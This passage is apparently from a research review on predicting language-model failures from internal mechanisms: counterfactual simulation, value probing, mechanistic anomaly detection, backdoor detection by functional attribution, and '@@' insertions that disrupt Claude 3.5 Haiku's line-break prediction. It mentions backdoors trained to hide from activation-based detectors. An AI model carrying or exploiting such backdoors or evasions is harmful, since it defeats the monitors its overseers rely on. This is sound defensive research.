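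The researchers repeated the study with 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The presence of an attention head that put substantial weight on the main auxiliary predicted that a model would follow the second rule, with an AUROC of 0.76.

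This result is modest, because guessing "main clause" for every model would have been nearly as accurate. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% followed the main-clause rule, compared with about 67% of all 79 models, as calculated from the published figures.

### Ablations that strengthen the predicted rule

If hierarchical heads carry out the nested rule, disabling them should make models follow it less. Li and colleagues tested this by making every attention head spread its weight equally over all earlier positions. After this change, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nested rule less, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more. Both kinds of head predicted equally well that a model had learned the nested rule, yet the sign-matching heads interfered with it. Disabling one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

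This result came from classifying the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When the researchers classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the predictions, ablation tended to lower nested accuracy for both types. A head's type can change between the two kinds of string, and 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured the marked positions on new ones. So the heads that interfere with the rule aren't exactly the ones that predicted it. In the question experiment, disabling the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

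The ablations lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average, even in models whose answers to new strings changed a lot. Across models, the effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If so, an ablation that changes nothing in-distribution is weak evidence that the model doesn't need the ablated part on other inputs.

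### Checking the mechanism on each input

Huang and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether a single language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, will answer a particular input correctly. They assume that a model that solves a task reliably uses a systematic mechanism to do so. If the model stops using that mechanism on a new input, its answer is more likely to be wrong.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, builds on the interchange interventions and Distributed Alignment Search described earlier. The investigator starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate step and a set of familiar inputs that the model answers correctly, then proceeds as follows:

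1. Find the directions in the activations that carry the result of the intermediate step.
2. Run the new input and save its activations along those directions.
3. Insert the saved values into the model's activations on $k$ familiar inputs, one at a time.
4. For each familiar input, work out which answer should follow if the saved values carry the right result.
5. Compare these predicted answers with the model's actual answers.

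In the simplest version, the score is the share that match:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}_i^{\text{swapped}} = \text{answer}_i^{\text{predicted}}\right]$$

For example, suppose an investigator asks a model whether a price of 12 in an unfamiliar currency lies between 3 and 8. The investigator saves the result of the model's upper-bound check and inserts it into ten questions about prices in dollars whose answer is "yes". Since 12 is above the upper bound, all ten answers should change to "no". If nine do, the check probably worked as usual and the model's original answer deserves some trust, though it would deserve less if only five changed.

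The hypothesis has to be right about which steps are necessary. On these price questions, the model seemed to answer "no" as soon as the price failed the lower-bound check, so a missing upper-bound check is harmless when the price is below the lower bound.

The method can also miss mistakes that pass through the normal mechanism. In a task about which country a city is in, the predicted answer is the model's own answer to the new question. If the model retrieves the wrong country but represents it in the usual way, the swap will make the model give that wrong country as its answer to every familiar question. This matches the prediction, so the score will be high.

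Value probing is a faster alternative. It uses the same directions, but instead of inserting their values into other inputs, it trains a linear classifier to read the intermediate result from them. For a new input, the score is the classifier's probability for the most likely result:

$$\text{score} = \max_j\, p(\text{result}_j \mid \text{activations along the directions})$$

If the classifier gives the upper-bound check a 55% probability of "true" and 45% of "false", the score is 0.55, which suggests that the model's activations don't clearly represent either result. Huang and colleagues hope that the score will also be low when the activations are unlike any familiar ones. But the score of a linear classifier with two possible results rises with an activation's distance from the decision boundary, so a very unusual activation may get a high score.

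### Results on five tasks

The five tasks were judging whether a price lies in a range, finding the name that isn't repeated in a sentence, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and obeying an instruction to reveal nothing about Harry Potter. For each task, the researchers made two changes to the prompts that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the task. Each test set had equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

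They compared the new methods with two existing ones. A confidence score is the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of its own answer. A correctness probe is a linear probe trained to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the ten changed settings, using the best confidence score in each and a probe on the last token of the prompt:

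| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after (%) | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency | 96, 91 | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 98, 83 | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Country, Japanese template | 90, 86 | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Country, examples all from Suriname | 90, 78 | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
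| Multiple choice, distracting option | 65, 55 | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 97, 96 | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 97, 92 | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings. The correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.955 on familiar prompts, but changing the currency symbol in price questions brought it close to chance.

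Using causally relevant activations explains only part of the advantage. A correctness probe trained on those activations scored 0.693 in the new currency, not much better than the ordinary probe. Swapping the activations into other inputs helped much more. The way of comparing answers also mattered. The version that scored 0.856 extracts "yes" or "no" from the model's reply, while a version that used the probabilities of the reply's opening tokens scored only 0.624, no better than confidence.

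A detector with an AUROC of 0.856 would still raise many false alarms. It might flag 75% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. The model gets about 90 of every 1,000 price questions in the new currency wrong, so the detector would flag about 68 wrong answers and 182 correct ones.

### When confidence scores are enough

Confidence scores did about as well as the internal methods when answers were short and the change in inputs was small. On familiar multiple-choice questions, the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.785 for counterfactual simulation. The questions cover 57 subjects, from international law to abstract algebra, and the hypothesis described only how the model picks an option, not how it works out the answer.

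In the country task, the comparison depends on the size of the change. The prompt gave two examples of cities from one country and then asked about a city elsewhere. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the two methods predicted its errors about equally well (0.933 for confidence and 0.932 for counterfactual simulation). When they came from Suriname, the model was right only 72% of the time in this version of the test. The score for confidence fell to 0.739, while the score for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

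Counterfactual simulation also takes much more computation than a confidence score. For price questions, where the researchers used up to 98 tokens of the model's reply, a confidence score needs about 98 runs of the network, and counterfactual simulation with ten familiar inputs needs about 980. Counterfactual simulation also needs a search for the right directions, which used 10,000 pairs of inputs. The researchers didn't try it on a model with 70 billion weights because it would have taken too much computation. Value probing needs about half as many runs as a confidence score but was usually less accurate than counterfactual simulation.

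Unlike a correctness probe, counterfactual simulation doesn't need any examples of wrong answers, which is an advantage when errors are rare or hard to collect. But it requires someone to know roughly how the model solves the task. Huang and colleagues found that hypotheses that better predicted the effects of swaps on familiar inputs generally also predicted correctness better. This relationship disappeared once the predictions were nearly perfect, perhaps because some early steps in the computation work normally whether or not the final answer is right.

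### Predicting for many models and for one input

The two studies appear to disagree about causality because they predicted different things. Huang and colleagues predicted which of a single model's answers would be wrong, and found that the most robust predictors were features the model uses to produce its answers. Li and colleagues compared many models and predicted which rule each would follow, using heads that could have no effect on that behaviour or even work against it.

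Suppose a hundred networks learn to recognize cows, and the ones that rely on shape also tend to develop a unit that responds to hooves. Even if removing the unit changes nothing, its presence can help a buyer choose between the networks, because training that produces the unit usually also produces reliance on shape. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance, though no one thinks the hair affects the drug.

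Once the buyer has chosen a network, the hoof unit is present for every photograph, so its presence can't be used to predict which ones the network will get wrong. Its activity might be, if it correlates with the errors. But if the network doesn't use the unit, its activity doesn't affect the answer, and a correlation that holds on familiar photographs may not hold on others. A feature that the network uses is more likely to remain informative, because changing it changes the answer.

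Both studies support this concern about correlations. Training settings no longer predicted a model's rule when the settings were new, and the correctness probe's accuracy fell to near chance when the currency changed. Predictions from attention patterns also became less accurate on new settings, but the drop was smaller.

A laboratory with many training runs of similar models could choose between them by looking for internal signs that a model has learned a good or bad rule. It would still have to test some of the models on unfamiliar inputs to confirm that a sign works. Someone with only one finished model can't compare runs and needs a method that predicts failure on individual inputs. Neither study shows that its approach works on open-ended tasks, where nobody can list the possible rules or steps in advance.

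### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Unlike counterfactual simulation, mechanistic anomaly detection tries to work without a hypothesis about the mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the aim as flagging outputs that the model produced for abnormal reasons, even if nobody can say what those reasons are. The idea goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in 2022. The investigator collects trusted inputs on which the model behaves normally, records what happens inside the model, and raises an alarm when a new input causes something different there, even if the answer looks fine.

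A common way to measure the difference is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used in an early test. For a vector of internal measurements $x$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ on the trusted data, it is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Because the distance uses the covariance matrix, it is larger for unusual combinations of measurements, even when each value is common on its own. Suppose one internal measurement tracks the animal's shape and another tracks the ground. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A cow on grass at (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0, while a cow on sand at (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5. The detector would flag the cow on sand, as it should if the model relies on the ground. But it would also flag this cow if the model carried information about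 the ground without using it, so the distance alone doesn't show whether the model's reason for its answer is unusual or only the input is.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a wide range of detectors on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one list, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another list, such as Bob. The trusted data consisted of easy questions with Alice-type names, and the detectors had to pick out the hard questions with Bob-type names.

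The earlier version of this test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each type and tested the detectors on names that weren't in the trusted data. With these changes, the task was at least as hard as before for one standard detector on every dataset except one.

One of their better detectors had an average AUROC of 0.936 on a Mistral model but 0.791 on a Llama model, even though it could also use the unlabelled test questions. On the Llama model's tasks outside arithmetic, average scores were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked on all models and tasks. The researchers concluded that such methods might help in low-stakes uses but aren't ready for high-stakes ones.

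The same detector also worked on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer, scoring 0.926 on Mistral and 0.806 on Llama. However, it may have responded to how the model represents Bob-type names in general rather than to the faulty rule.

### Explaining an answer by trusted examples

A newer approach avoids measuring distances between activations, because an attacker can design inputs whose activations look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead adapt the influence functions used to trace behaviour to training data. They ask whether any trusted examples can account for the model's answer:

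1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights.
2. For each copy, record the loss on every trusted example.
3. Record the loss on the new input too, treating the original model's answer as the correct one.
4. Calculate how closely the loss on the new input rises and falls with the losses on the trusted examples.

In the basic version, the score is the average correlation over the $n$ trusted examples:

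$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_{\mathbf{w}}\big(\ell(z_i;\mathbf{w}),\, \ell(x,\hat{y};\mathbf{w})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the altered weights, $\ell$ the loss, $z_i$ a trusted example and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer to $x$. If the model recognizes a new cow by its shape, weight changes that damage shape recognition will raise the loss on both that cow and the trusted cows. If it answered "cow" because of a hidden mark that an attacker planted, its answer depends on different weights and the correlation should be low.

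Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, where an attacker trains a model to give a chosen output whenever a trigger appears. On image models, across seven attacks and four datasets, their method had an average defence effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best. On language models, its AUROC was consistently at least 0.98, including on models that attackers had trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors. Evidence that it detects other anomalies, such as out-of-distribution images, is preliminary.

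Backdoors are convenient to study because the researcher knows which outputs have an abnormal cause, but they are probably easier to detect than shortcuts learned from the data. Those shortcuts are often part of the model's normal behaviour, whereas an attacker wants a backdoor to leave normal behaviour unchanged. A backdoor therefore tends to depend on weights that have little effect on trusted examples, which is the theoretical reason Keenan and colleagues give for why their method works.

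Suppose a classifier relies on grass, and the trusted set contains photographs of cows on grass. The classifier then labels a camel on grass "cow". Weight changes that weaken its response to grass will raise the loss on the camel and on the trusted cows together, so the correlation will be high and there will be no alarm. To catch this error, the trusted set would have to consist of examples that the classifier gets right for the right reason, such as cows on sand. Choosing those examples requires at least suspecting that the shortcut exists.

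### Building an input to mislead the model

An investigator can use a proposed mechanism to design an unusual input rather than wait for one. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The task is harder than it looks because the model receives a list of tokens with no indication of their length in characters.

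By their account, the model keeps an estimate of the number of characters since the last line break. It compares this with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left, then compares that room with the length of the word it predicts next. If the word won't fit, the model predicts a line break instead. In one test prompt, the next word was "aluminum", which was too long for the line, and the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

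Some attention heads involved in the count normally give a large weight to the previous line break. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads on a wider range of text and found that they sometimes gave weight to the characters "@@" instead. These characters separate sections in records of code changes, where it can make sense to start counting from them. They have nothing to do with line length in ordinary prose, but if the account of the heads was right, they should still disrupt the count there.

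The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length. The heads then gave weight to the inserted characters as well as to the line break, and the model no longer correctly predicted a line break. The same kind of insertion also led the model to answer incorrectly when they asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

To check whether any odd characters would confuse the model, researchers tried 180 different pairs in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely next token. A few badly disrupted the line-break prediction, and most of these also looked like pieces of code or separators. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to lower the probability of a line break more, which supports the proposed mechanism over general confusion.

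This is close to what Lee and colleagues ask for, because the account of the heads suggested a specific input to test, and the model's answer might not have changed. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to find this failure, since few people would think of putting "@@" in the middle of a sentence about metals. But the comparison of 180 pairs used a single prompt, and Gurnee and colleagues found the other disruptive pairs by trial rather than prediction. They also chose a task that the model does very well and whose inputs are easy to alter precisely. They made little progress when they first tried to work out the mechanism with only probes and activation patching, because they didn't yet know which quantities to look for.
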